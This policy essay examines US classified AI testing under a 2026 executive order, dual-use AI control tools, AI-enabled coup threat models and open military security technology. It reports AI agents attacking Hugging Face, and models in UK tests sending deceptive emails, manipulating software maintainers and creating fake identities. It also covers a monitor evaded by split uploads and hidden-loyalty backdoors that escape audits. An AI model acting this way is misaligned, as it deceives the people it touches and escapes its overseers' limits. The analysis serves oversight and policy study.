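The US government decided in 2026 to classify part of its testing of AI models. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting White House advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

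The other was a voluntary framework, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

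Under the text of the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often say instead that the period ends with the public release.

NIST has only a small role in this. Officials had to consult it when designing the process, but the order does not list it among the bodies the NSA's director consults about a particular model. NIST's predecessor lost a similar contest with the NSA over computer security in 1980.

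The process measures what a model can do, not whether people can control it. A typical cyber test gives a model a program with a known flaw and records whether the model can find the flaw and use it to break in. This indicates how much damage a hacker could do with the model. It does not show whether the model would stay in its sandbox, whether a monitor would notice if it left, or whether anyone could stop it. To attack Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents needed hacking skill, but they also needed a badly isolated package service and several days without an effective alarm.

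A capability test still helps with control, because a model that is better at hacking needs a stronger sandbox. But testing the sandbox would require officials to examine the developer's systems as well as the model. The order does not include such an examination, though the framework might.

### Is the framework voluntary?

The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic an export-control directive and gave the company ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 came back first for a group of trusted partners whose names the government has not published, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

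OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the administration had approved the release.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The centre leans left, but Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market policy institute, has also complained of a "de facto licensing regime". The centre concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, developers have a strong reason to volunteer after seeing the government take a competitor's best models off the market in an afternoon.

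### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. An unnamed White House official then suggested to reporters that it was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names most of those present. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says most smaller and open-source developers were not invited.

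Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources briefed on the White House meetings. They said a covered model is a closed model that has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define either condition. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 2026). The same article reported in September that there was still no public standard for reporting incidents and that companies did not know who would review their models.

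The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that anyone can download and run them. It also states that it does not restrict open models after release. Officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

A voluntary scheme could hardly have covered the strongest open models, many of which are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". It could more plausibly have covered American open models. A review before release would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

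American developers of open models are unsure whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review, but customers may prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

One reported term does concern control. It would keep the model in a high-security environment for the 30 days, with all access logged and only limited use by the developer's own employees. This might prevent some accidents, since one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. But it could also keep the developer's safety researchers from studying a new model for up to a month, when they have the most reason to study it.

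### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked for the names of the participating companies, the framework's legal authority, and the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government had set up under the same order. It sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) makes clear that the group was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking and that the government had already shown the framework to private companies.

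The White House science office soon released 132 pages with nearly all of the text blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to the narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list.

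| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and the privacy of internal and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | The privacy of internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

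The government offered the draft executive order as its only record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and listed no document that sets out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The framework may have been classified after that remark, or the official may have been wrong. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

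### Which parts of a test need to be secret?

Testers have good reasons to keep some parts of a test secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, so Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions private.

Some results are also sensitive because criminals might learn from a detailed report which model writes the best attack code, or which defences it can already defeat. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. A columnist at Semafor described a military reason for secrecy as well. Early access gives the government a head start in attacking and defending computers, and it would want to keep what it learns private.

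The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the procedure, including who reviews a model, how long the review takes, how a company can dispute the result and what qualifies a trusted partner. IARPA, an intelligence agency, has already done something similar. In its TrojAI programme, it kept the test models secret but published the rules, the scoring method and the results.

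The Semafor columnist pointed out that nobody uses secret tests to approve drugs or cars. The columnist explained the secrecy by saying that officials have little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a language model as safe. That may be true, but outside criticism would be especially useful if the framework is only a rough first attempt.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Liu proposes adding independent assessors with security clearances.

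Errors are likely because a hacking score depends heavily on how testers set up the test. A model that fails a task in one hour might succeed in ten, or with better software tools, so hurried testers will underestimate it. IARPA's public report let other researchers learn that TrojAI's perfect scores had depended on easy targets.

A threshold can also miss later changes to a model, since a developer can train it further after the government has tested it, and the extra training may give it new abilities. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends that any threshold, public or classified, serve only as a first screen. Officials would combine it with other checks, including checks for later changes and incident reports.

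The remaining objection is about competition. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. Companies that have seen the rules can design their models and schedules around them, while newcomers have to guess. Trusted partners also gain an advantage because they can use a powerful model before their competitors. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether officials had chosen a partner for its role in protecting infrastructure or for its political connections. There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners for their political connections.

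Similarly, the patent studies found that secrecy did the most harm to firms that did not already work for the government. The framework keeps rules secret instead of inventions, but it also leaves the companies closest to the government best informed.

### American and British testing

CAISI, the American civilian testing centre, has its own voluntary agreements with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute, and have since renegotiated the terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release.

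In classified settings, CAISI's testers can use secret information about how foreign hackers operate, which should make their tests more realistic. They can still write an unclassified summary, but someone has to check that it reveals no secrets, and CAISI may be too small to spare staff for this. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, though it had stopped publishing its research by November. CAISI risks less by publishing the weaknesses of a Chinese competitor than those of an American company whose cooperation is voluntary.

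Britain's AI Security Institute has published findings that were awkward for AI developers and for itself. Nolan reports that in July 2026, during the institute's cybersecurity tests, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

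The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers, so the tests do not show how the models would behave in ordinary use. The institute did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets, and it began building network controls and live monitoring for future tests.

A capability score might have left all of this out, since it records only whether a model completed its task. The unauthorised actions are better evidence about control than the score is. Because the institute published them, other testers could check whether their own experiments were properly isolated. If the same thing happened in a classified American test, officials could warn other testers privately, but only if they knew who was running similar tests.

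The framework may also affect how early Britain can test American models. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. If the American government has exclusive access to the model for 30 days, the British institute will have less time to find problems before release, unless the institute counts as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

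### Limits that companies impose

AI companies also restrict what outsiders may publish about their models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over publication.

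The companies worried that "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a company and see far more than an ordinary customer, might later take trade secrets to a competitor. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators as they worked, and another was to stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at the same time.

These fears are reasonable, but trade secrets are hard to separate from safety information. For example, a description of how a company trains its model to follow instructions might be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model deceives its users. Another person told Reuters that this overlap had led to arguments and redactions in past dealings with the companies.

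Companies can choose to be open. OpenAI invited outside evaluators to study the attack on Hugging Face. About six weeks after the attack, the evaluators published their own analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Protect Democracy cites both reports as examples of the openness that safety research needs. But the evaluators needed OpenAI's invitation, and a company with more to hide might not have invited them.

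Classified test results are harder to disclose than results that only a contract keeps confidential. An evaluator who breaks a contract might face a lawsuit and lose access to future models, but someone who leaks classified information can go to prison. A company can release an evaluator from a contract at any time, but it cannot declassify a government report about its own model.

Classification and commercial confidentiality can reinforce each other. The executive order makes the government's access to models subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so an unclassified result might still stay secret for commercial reasons. The government also cited both security and commercial reasons for withholding the names of its trusted partners, which it said came from companies' confidential customer lists.

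### An illustration: one finding, two routes

In an invented example, a small company sells a monitor that reads the activity records of AI agents and raises an alarm if an agent seems to be stealing data. Its customers include an AI developer, a bank and an army. A tester discovers that the monitor catches 95% of agents that copy a stolen file in one piece, but only 10% of those that split it into many small uploads.

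On the public route, the tester works for an independent institute. The institute tells the monitor's maker at once, gives it 90 days to fix the problem, and then publishes the method and the failure rate, but not the exact instructions it gave the agents. On the classified route, the tester works for the NSA and finds the same weakness while reviewing a covered frontier model. The NSA classifies the report as Secret.

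| Who might learn of the weakness | Public route | Classified route |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's maker | The first day | If officials decide to tell it and it has staff with clearances |
| The AI developer | When the maker warns its customers, or after 90 days | If officials share the report with its cleared staff |
| The army | When the maker warns its customers, or after 90 days | Quickly, if its staff have a need to know |
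| The bank | When the maker warns its customers, or after 90 days | If officials issue an unclassified warning |
| Academics and rival makers | After 90 days | If they find it themselves |
| Attackers | After 90 days | If they find it themselves or someone leaks it |

The maker could fix the monitor by having it add up an agent's uploads over a day. On the public route, rival companies would then check their own monitors for the same weakness. An academic might repeat the test and find that the institute had exaggerated the problem, because real agents rarely split files that way. The bank would be safer once it installed the update. A customer that ignored the update would be in more danger after 90 days, because attackers would know what to try.

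If the test were classified, the army might get its warning sooner, and attackers would get no help from a published report. But the people who could fix the monitor might never hear about the problem. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. A cleared engineer at the developer might know that the monitor was failing but be unable to explain why to the colleagues who ran it. The NSA might also prefer to keep the weakness secret and exploit it in foreign systems that use the same monitor. GOLD EAGLE might be able to pass on a warning, but Protect Democracy complains that outsiders cannot tell whether GOLD EAGLE handles failures of this kind.

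Even on the public route, a contract could limit who learns the results. If the institute had tested the monitor inside the AI developer under an agreement that let the company block publication, the developer and perhaps the maker would learn of the weakness, but the bank and the academics might not.

Much depends on how soon an attacker would find the weakness anyway. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of this each month. The chance that an attacker has found it after *n* months is

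1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 14 per cent after three months and 71 per cent after two years. Three months of secrecy while the maker prepares a fix would therefore carry a fairly small risk. Two years of secrecy without a fix would probably leave the bank exposed to an attack that the government had known about all along. The case for longer secrecy is better if nobody knows how to repair the monitor, because publication would then help attackers more than it helped customers. Even then, a customer who knew about the weakness could stop relying on the monitor and restrict what its agents may upload.

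## How can tools for controlling AI serve military power or repression?

Even a monitor that works well and has no secret weakness can be misused, because its owner can use it to watch something other than an AI agent. Most AI control tools are dual-use in this way, since the same technique can protect people or help someone harm or dominate them. The table lists the main kinds of tool and how strong the public evidence is for the harmful use of each.

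| Kind of tool | Protective use | Other use | Evidence for the other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and refusal training | Withhold help with weapons and crime | Censor political speech | Strong, mainly from China |
| Monitors | Catch an agent that steals data | Watch employees or citizens | Possible, but no known case of a converted agent monitor |
| Reading and steering a model's internals | Find and reduce deception | Make a model deceptive or partisan | Laboratory experiments |
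| Detectors of planted faults | Reject a sabotaged model | Learn which faults escape notice | Possible, but no known case |
| Cyber tests | Measure how dangerous a model is | Choose and improve models for attacks | Likely, but no public record |
| Containment | Keep an agent away from outside systems | Keep outsiders from seeing how an agency uses a model | Real, as a side effect of classified networks |
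| Formal verification | Keep hackers out of a vehicle | Make a military drone harder to stop | Tests on real aircraft |

### Censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe three points at which a developer can control what a model tells people. The developer can remove material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The developer can then train the model further to prefer some answers and refuse others. While the model is running, the developer can use hidden instructions and classifiers to change or block answers. Changing the training data has the deepest effect but takes the most money and skill, while whoever runs the model can rewrite the hidden instructions in minutes.

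Chinese developers use all three. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, they filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords, and the internet regulator requires them to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. They also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Financial Times journalists watched one model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A filter that deletes bomb-making instructions can work the same way.

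With effective filters, a government can allow a model that writes excellent software but never discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre. A government can censor AI without such tools by banning models, as China has done with Western ones, but the country then also loses whatever the models are good for.

Private owners can impose their politics too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon shifted, apparently because of new hidden instructions. One of these was to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok later praised Hitler.

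### Monitoring people

A monitor that searches an AI agent's records for suspicious actions could search an employee's emails in much the same way. Even when used only on agents, it monitors their users to some extent, because records of an agent's actions usually include its user's requests. An army that logs every request to its AI assistants could find out which officers have asked whether an order is legal.

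The expense of having people read communications has protected most people from surveillance until now. In an essay for CEPA, Elly Rostoum imagines an NSA linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. The agency would save someone so rare for its most important targets, but software with the same skill would cost almost nothing to use on everyone else. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar point about the records of Americans' movements and web browsing that the government can legally buy. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

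A monitor that is accurate enough for AI agents could still be too inaccurate to use on people. If it flagged 99 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else, then in a population of a million that included 100 spies, it would flag 99 spies and about 10,000 innocent people. An engineer might check a false alarm about an AI agent in a few minutes, but a false alarm about a person could lead to an arrest. A government that mainly wants to frighten its critics may tolerate these errors.

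The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot tell which kind of monitoring it is helping with. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that journalists, police officers and stalkers can all use the same methods to build a profile of someone from public information. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on using public sources to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, notes that publishing detailed descriptions of the warning signs would also help anyone who wanted to build a system that avoided them.

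### Steering and loyalty

Interpretability researchers can strengthen a trait such as honesty in a model by finding the pattern of internal numbers that goes with it and inserting that pattern while the model is running. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that the same technique can make a model less honest. The technique requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it unless the model is open or somebody steals it.

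Training from human feedback also works regardless of the developer's purpose. People choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The procedure works equally well whether the people are a cross-section of the public or officials of a ruling party. In a later variant, an AI model makes the comparisons by following a written list of principles. The paper that introduced this variant acknowledges that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

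A developer could use such training to make a model loyal to one person. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to a politician. They found that outside testing mostly missed it, while checks of the training data could find it.

Models may also favour a superior without anyone intending it. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, told eight models that they reported to a company's chief executive, its board or an outside auditor, and asked for advice on whether to cut investment. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached a target. In half the trials the company was on course to miss the target, and a cut could rescue the bonus. So and Imas scored each answer from 0 (keep all the spending) to 100 (cut all of it), and measured how far the threat to the bonus raised the score. The increase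 was 8.1 points for models that reported to the chief executive and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor, so the effect of the reporting line was

8.1 − 4.3 = 3.8 points

This effect is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A follow-up with four models gives better evidence. The threat to the bonus raised the score by 12.2 points when the money would go to the model's own supervisor, and by 4.2 points when it would go to another executive. Three of the original eight models showed no significant response to the chief executive's bonus, and most of the eight were old or small by the standards of late 2026. Giving advice about a research budget is also very different from responding to a military order.

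### Faults, attacks and isolation

Researchers who want to detect planted faults have to plant some first, as NIST did in thousands of models for the TrojAI program. An agency with a secret detector and access to everyone else's could learn which faults those detectors miss. No public evidence shows an agency planting a fault in an AI model, but the NSA's apparent trapdoor in the Dual EC random number generator is a reason not to rule it out.

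Developers can use a cyber test to make a model better at breaking into computer systems, by training the model, testing it again and keeping the changes that raise its score. Military buyers have an obvious use for such a model, since Amodei lists cyber operations among the jobs for which American agencies used Claude.

Isolating a model on a classified network makes it hard for the model to reach the public internet and for its developer to see what users are doing with it. This may be why Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in a particular air strike.

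Formal verification can serve civilian or military purposes without modification. For example, software that keeps hackers out of a medical delivery drone will also keep them out of an armed one.

### Does dependable military AI raise or lower the risk?

Any tool that makes an AI system dependable also gives an army more reason to use that system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an unaligned AI system is very hard to misuse on a catastrophic scale, because carrying out a plan with many steps requires a system that reliably does what its user wants. They focus mainly on future AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, but they think a milder form of the problem may exist today.

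In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei did not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current models were "simply not reliable enough" and that proper oversight did not yet exist. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon improve reliability, but by Amodei's account the Pentagon did not accept. Success in that research would have removed much of the company's reason for refusing.

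A simple formula shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose that armed forces use AI on *N* missions. Each has a probability *p* of an accidental failure, which does an average harm *h*. Let *w* be the average wrongful harm per mission that comes from the system working as its user intended, for example in illegal surveillance. Then

expected harm = N × (p × h + w)

Reliability tools lower the share of missions that fail (*p*), but not the share that are wrongful uses working as intended (*w*). The argument against these tools is that they also raise the number of missions (*N*). If a tool cut failures from one mission in 100 to one in 1,000, and the army responded by running 10,000 missions instead of 100, expected failures would rise from one to ten. Wrongful uses that worked as intended would increase a hundredfold if their share of missions stayed the same.

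One counterargument is that armed forces will use AI whether or not it works well. If so, the amount of use is roughly fixed, and a lower failure rate means fewer strikes on the wrong building and fewer machines that an enemy can take over. A dependable system might also replace people who make more mistakes than it does.

Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept the risk of imperfect alignment and halved its independent testing office, so doubts about reliability do not seem to be holding back deployment much. But the Army's request for Project Griffin suggests that reliability still affects how AI is used, because its adjustable confidence thresholds would let officials give a more dependable agent more freedom. Rostoum expects something similar in targeting. As systems improve, people may go from making judgements to supervising them, and then to handling only the exceptions.

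The most useful evidence would be records of what armed forces did after testing their systems. If they regularly fielded systems that had failed the tests, better reliability would mostly prevent accidents. If good results led them to drop human approval or add new kinds of target, the tools would be increasing the use of these systems. Researchers would also need error rates for people doing the same jobs and a count of unlawful uses. That count would be very hard to get, because those responsible have strong reasons to hide such uses.

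Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that research on robustness may carry less risk of misuse. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving the same way when its inputs are strange or hostile, so the research does not directly change the system's goals. This is less reassuring in a war, because an army wants this protection against enemies who try to deceive its weapons.

### Could obedient AI help a small group seize power?

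Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to carry out orders, and workers can strike. AI systems that replaced these people would remove that check if they obeyed one person. The three researchers have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they describe three ways in which a small group might use them:

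- **Open loyalty.** A head of state insists that military and government AI systems put the leader's commands first.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains a model to serve that person covertly. If the model then helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on until it reaches systems that the armed forces use.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or take over other people's military robots.

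Coup plotters might not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

The proposed safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of AI systems, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. Developers would also disclose what their models can do, governments would oversee the developers, and software would enforce the terms of service. Several of these safeguards are themselves AI control tools. Searching for a hidden loyalty takes skills like those of the TrojAI teams, and a plotter in charge of the audit could use it to check that the loyalty was well hidden.

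A leader on the way to seizing power could remove many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that no one person could remove all of them, and that leaders may never try to seize power if they see no easy opportunity. Warning about such a coup could also backfire. A president who feared that opponents were planning one might put allies in charge of AI companies to prevent it, which could make a coup more likely.

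Another objection is that almost everyone would lose from a coup, including most of the powerful, so they should be able to unite against it. But they might not have time, because courts and legislatures work slowly and AI could improve quickly.

The third route also requires one group to have far better AI than everyone else. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies for its classified networks make such a lead less likely on the military side. The first route remains possible, because a commander could misuse eight companies' systems as easily as one company's if all the systems obeyed whoever was in charge. But armed forces still depend overwhelmingly on people, so a coup of this kind is a forecast for now.

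### Orders or the law

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. Its example, from a Supreme Court dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, is a president who orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison for obeying. No court can meaningfully punish an AI agent, so its refusal has to come from its training.

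O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that Congress pay for AI agents in policing, surveillance, prosecution and similar work only if the agents refuse to break a core set of laws. An agency would have to show this with a specified test before using them. Their longer account, *Law-Following AI* (2025), describes itself as only a first step. Much remains unsettled, including which laws the agents must follow and what they should do when the law is unclear.

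*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that the behaviour of trained models does not reduce to fixed rules, so designers cannot make lawbreaking impossible the way ordinary code can block an action. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage, because a model that has learned from human language can interpret laws that no programmer could turn into code. But a model may well understand a law and still break it in an untested situation.

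A law-following agent would also enforce bad laws. Chinese rules require AI output to reflect "socialist core values", so an agent that obeyed them would have to censor its output. In the United States, Amodei argues that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. An agent's behavior would also depend on who interprets the law for it. If the president's own lawyers do, it may behave much like an agent that simply follows orders.

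Refusals also create a safety problem, because developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people who can correct a system can also redirect it. Who can make corrections therefore matters a great deal.

### Keys, logs and contract terms

The developer sets some of a tool's traits while building it, such as the refusals trained into a model, but leaves others for the buyer to set later. For example, a monitor may be sold as a general tool for finding patterns in text. The buyer could then configure it to flag stolen passwords in an AI agent's log or complaints about a commander in soldiers' messages.

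Control over changes often comes down to a cryptographic key. A system can reject any update that lacks a valid digital signature, so whoever holds the signing key decides how the system behaves. To prevent one person from deciding alone, a designer can split the key *k* using a random number *a*:

b = k ⊕ a, so that a ⊕ b = k

Neither *a* nor *b* alone reveals anything about *k*, and the two holders have to combine them to sign an update. Splitting a key limits abuse only if the holders are independent of each other. The Clipper scheme also split its keys, but between two departments that both answer to the president.

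Designers can also make it hard to alter a log secretly. They can use a hash function H to give each new entry *e* a fingerprint *f* that also covers the fingerprint before it:

fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Deleting or changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. A court or inspector that keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint can later check the log for tampering without having stored any of the secret entries. This does not help if the system never recorded the action.

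A contract can require such features. The table compares terms that make a tool easier to abuse with terms that make it harder, and shows what a law-abiding buyer would give up by accepting the safer terms.

| Term | More open to abuse | Less open to abuse | Cost to a lawful buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model or its rules | One office can make them | Two independent bodies must agree | Slower repairs |
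| Logs | The user's own commander can delete them | An outside inspector can read them and detect deletions | More people with access to secrets |
| Scope of a monitor | The buyer can point it at any data | It covers agents' actions, and any other use needs approval | Less reuse of an expensive tool |
| Refusals | Any authorised user can override them | Users cannot override a core set | Some mistaken refusals of lawful orders |
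| Audits for hidden loyalties | The supplier or user does them | Several outside teams with clearances do them | Delay and expense |

These terms would do little to restrain a government that builds its own tools or controls its courts. They are most useful where independent institutions exist but officials might be tempted to bypass them.

The term on refusals would probably meet the most resistance, since a commander may have only minutes to act and the model could be wrong about the law. A compromise would let the commander override most refusals in an emergency, but automatically send a record of each override to an inspector outside the chain of command, and the commander would know that the inspector would read it.

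## Which arrangements have kept military-funded security technology open?

American defence agencies have invented, funded or reviewed several security technologies that outsiders can now examine and use. The table compares the main cases and two others where the agency disclosed less.

| Case | What became public | Who could check it | What the agency gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Encryption Standard, 2001 | Every entry, the reasons for its design and the criticisms of it | Anyone | Influence over the design, and probably the ability to read what it protects |
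| SELinux, 2000 | All the source code | Anyone | Very little |
| Ghidra, 2019 | The program and its source code | Anyone | Sole use of a good tool |
| Tor, 2002 | The design and source code | Anyone | Easy ways to trace its users |
| Simon and Speck, 2013 | Two families of ciphers, with few reasons for their design | Anyone could test the ciphers, but not the NSA's own analysis | Very little |
| Locks on nuclear weapons, 1962 | Their existence and purpose | Nobody outside the government | Almost nothing |

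### The contest for a new cipher

By 1997 DES was too weak. That year a large network of computers cracked a DES message in about five months by trying keys. Triple DES, which encrypts each block three times, fixed the problem, and NIST expected it to stay secure for a long time, but it was slow in software. NIST therefore invited designs for a faster replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Miles Smid, who started the project, had come from the NSA twenty years earlier.

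Cryptographers sent in 21 designs, and 15 met the entry conditions. Entrants had to explain their designs and agree to give up royalties if they won. They also had a reason to attack one another's work. Six cryptographers, several of them from rival teams, broke Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where the company presented it. NIST chose five finalists in August 1999 and polled the audience at the last conference the following April. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 86 favourable votes and 10 unfavourable, while IBM's entry got 13 favourable and 84 unfavourable. NIST chose Rijndael that October.

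Outsiders could check the part of the cipher whose design IBM and the NSA had kept secret in DES. The AES substitution table replaces eight bits with eight others according to a short published formula, which left the designers little room to hide a trapdoor. Anyone can confirm that a given input difference produces a particular output difference for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, a chance of 1 in 64. Daemen and Rijmen also proved that a difference must pass through at least 25 substitutions in any four rounds. An attacker's chance of predicting its whole path is therefore at most

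(1/64)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰

or about one in 10⁴⁵. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible message blocks to try, and AES has at least ten rounds.

The NSA was one of many reviewers. It published estimates of how fast the finalists would run in hardware, and it told NIST that all five were secure enough for unclassified government data. Its security analysis was not published, but nobody had to rely on that analysis. In 2003 the government approved AES with longer keys for Top Secret information. NIST had predicted that an open process would virtually rule out suspicion of a trapdoor, and it has largely been right. The best published attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key is only about four times faster than trying every key.

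NIST did miss one weakness during the contest. Its final report treated table look-ups as safe from attackers who measure how long a computation takes, but in 2005 Daniel J. Bernstein recovered an AES key from small differences in a server's response times. The weakness was in common programs for running the cipher rather than in the cipher itself.

### Code from the NSA and the Navy

An agency can release the code for technology it has already built. The NSA did this in December 2000 with SELinux, which adds compulsory access rules to the Linux operating system. An administrator labels every program and file and lists what each kind of program may do. If a web server may read web pages but not passwords, an intruder who takes over the server cannot read the passwords either. Owners can write their own rules, so SELinux, unlike the A1 systems, did not force the military's secrecy levels on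 civilians.

Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, asked for a general interface that rival security systems could also use, and SELinux became part of standard Linux through that interface in 2003. Android phones have fully enforced SELinux's rules since 2014, so it has reached far more people than any A1 product did. But it offers much weaker assurance than those products, because a flaw in Linux itself can let an attacker bypass the rules. After the Snowden leaks, people who distrusted NSA code could read SELinux themselves, and nobody has reported finding a backdoor in it.

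SELinux does not reveal how the NSA breaks into computers, so the agency gave up little by releasing it. Foreign governments can use it to protect their own machines, but that was also true of the A1 systems whose export the State Department had restricted.

Ghidra is more obviously dual-use. It turns a program's machine code back into code a person can read, which helps defenders understand a virus and helps attackers find flaws. WikiLeaks revealed its existence in 2017, and the NSA released it in March 2019, with the full source code a month later. Within hours of the release, a researcher found that Ghidra's debugging mode could let other computers on a network run commands on the user's machine. The agency gained outside help with repairs and recruits who already knew its software, without having to reveal any flaws its analysts had found with Ghidra.

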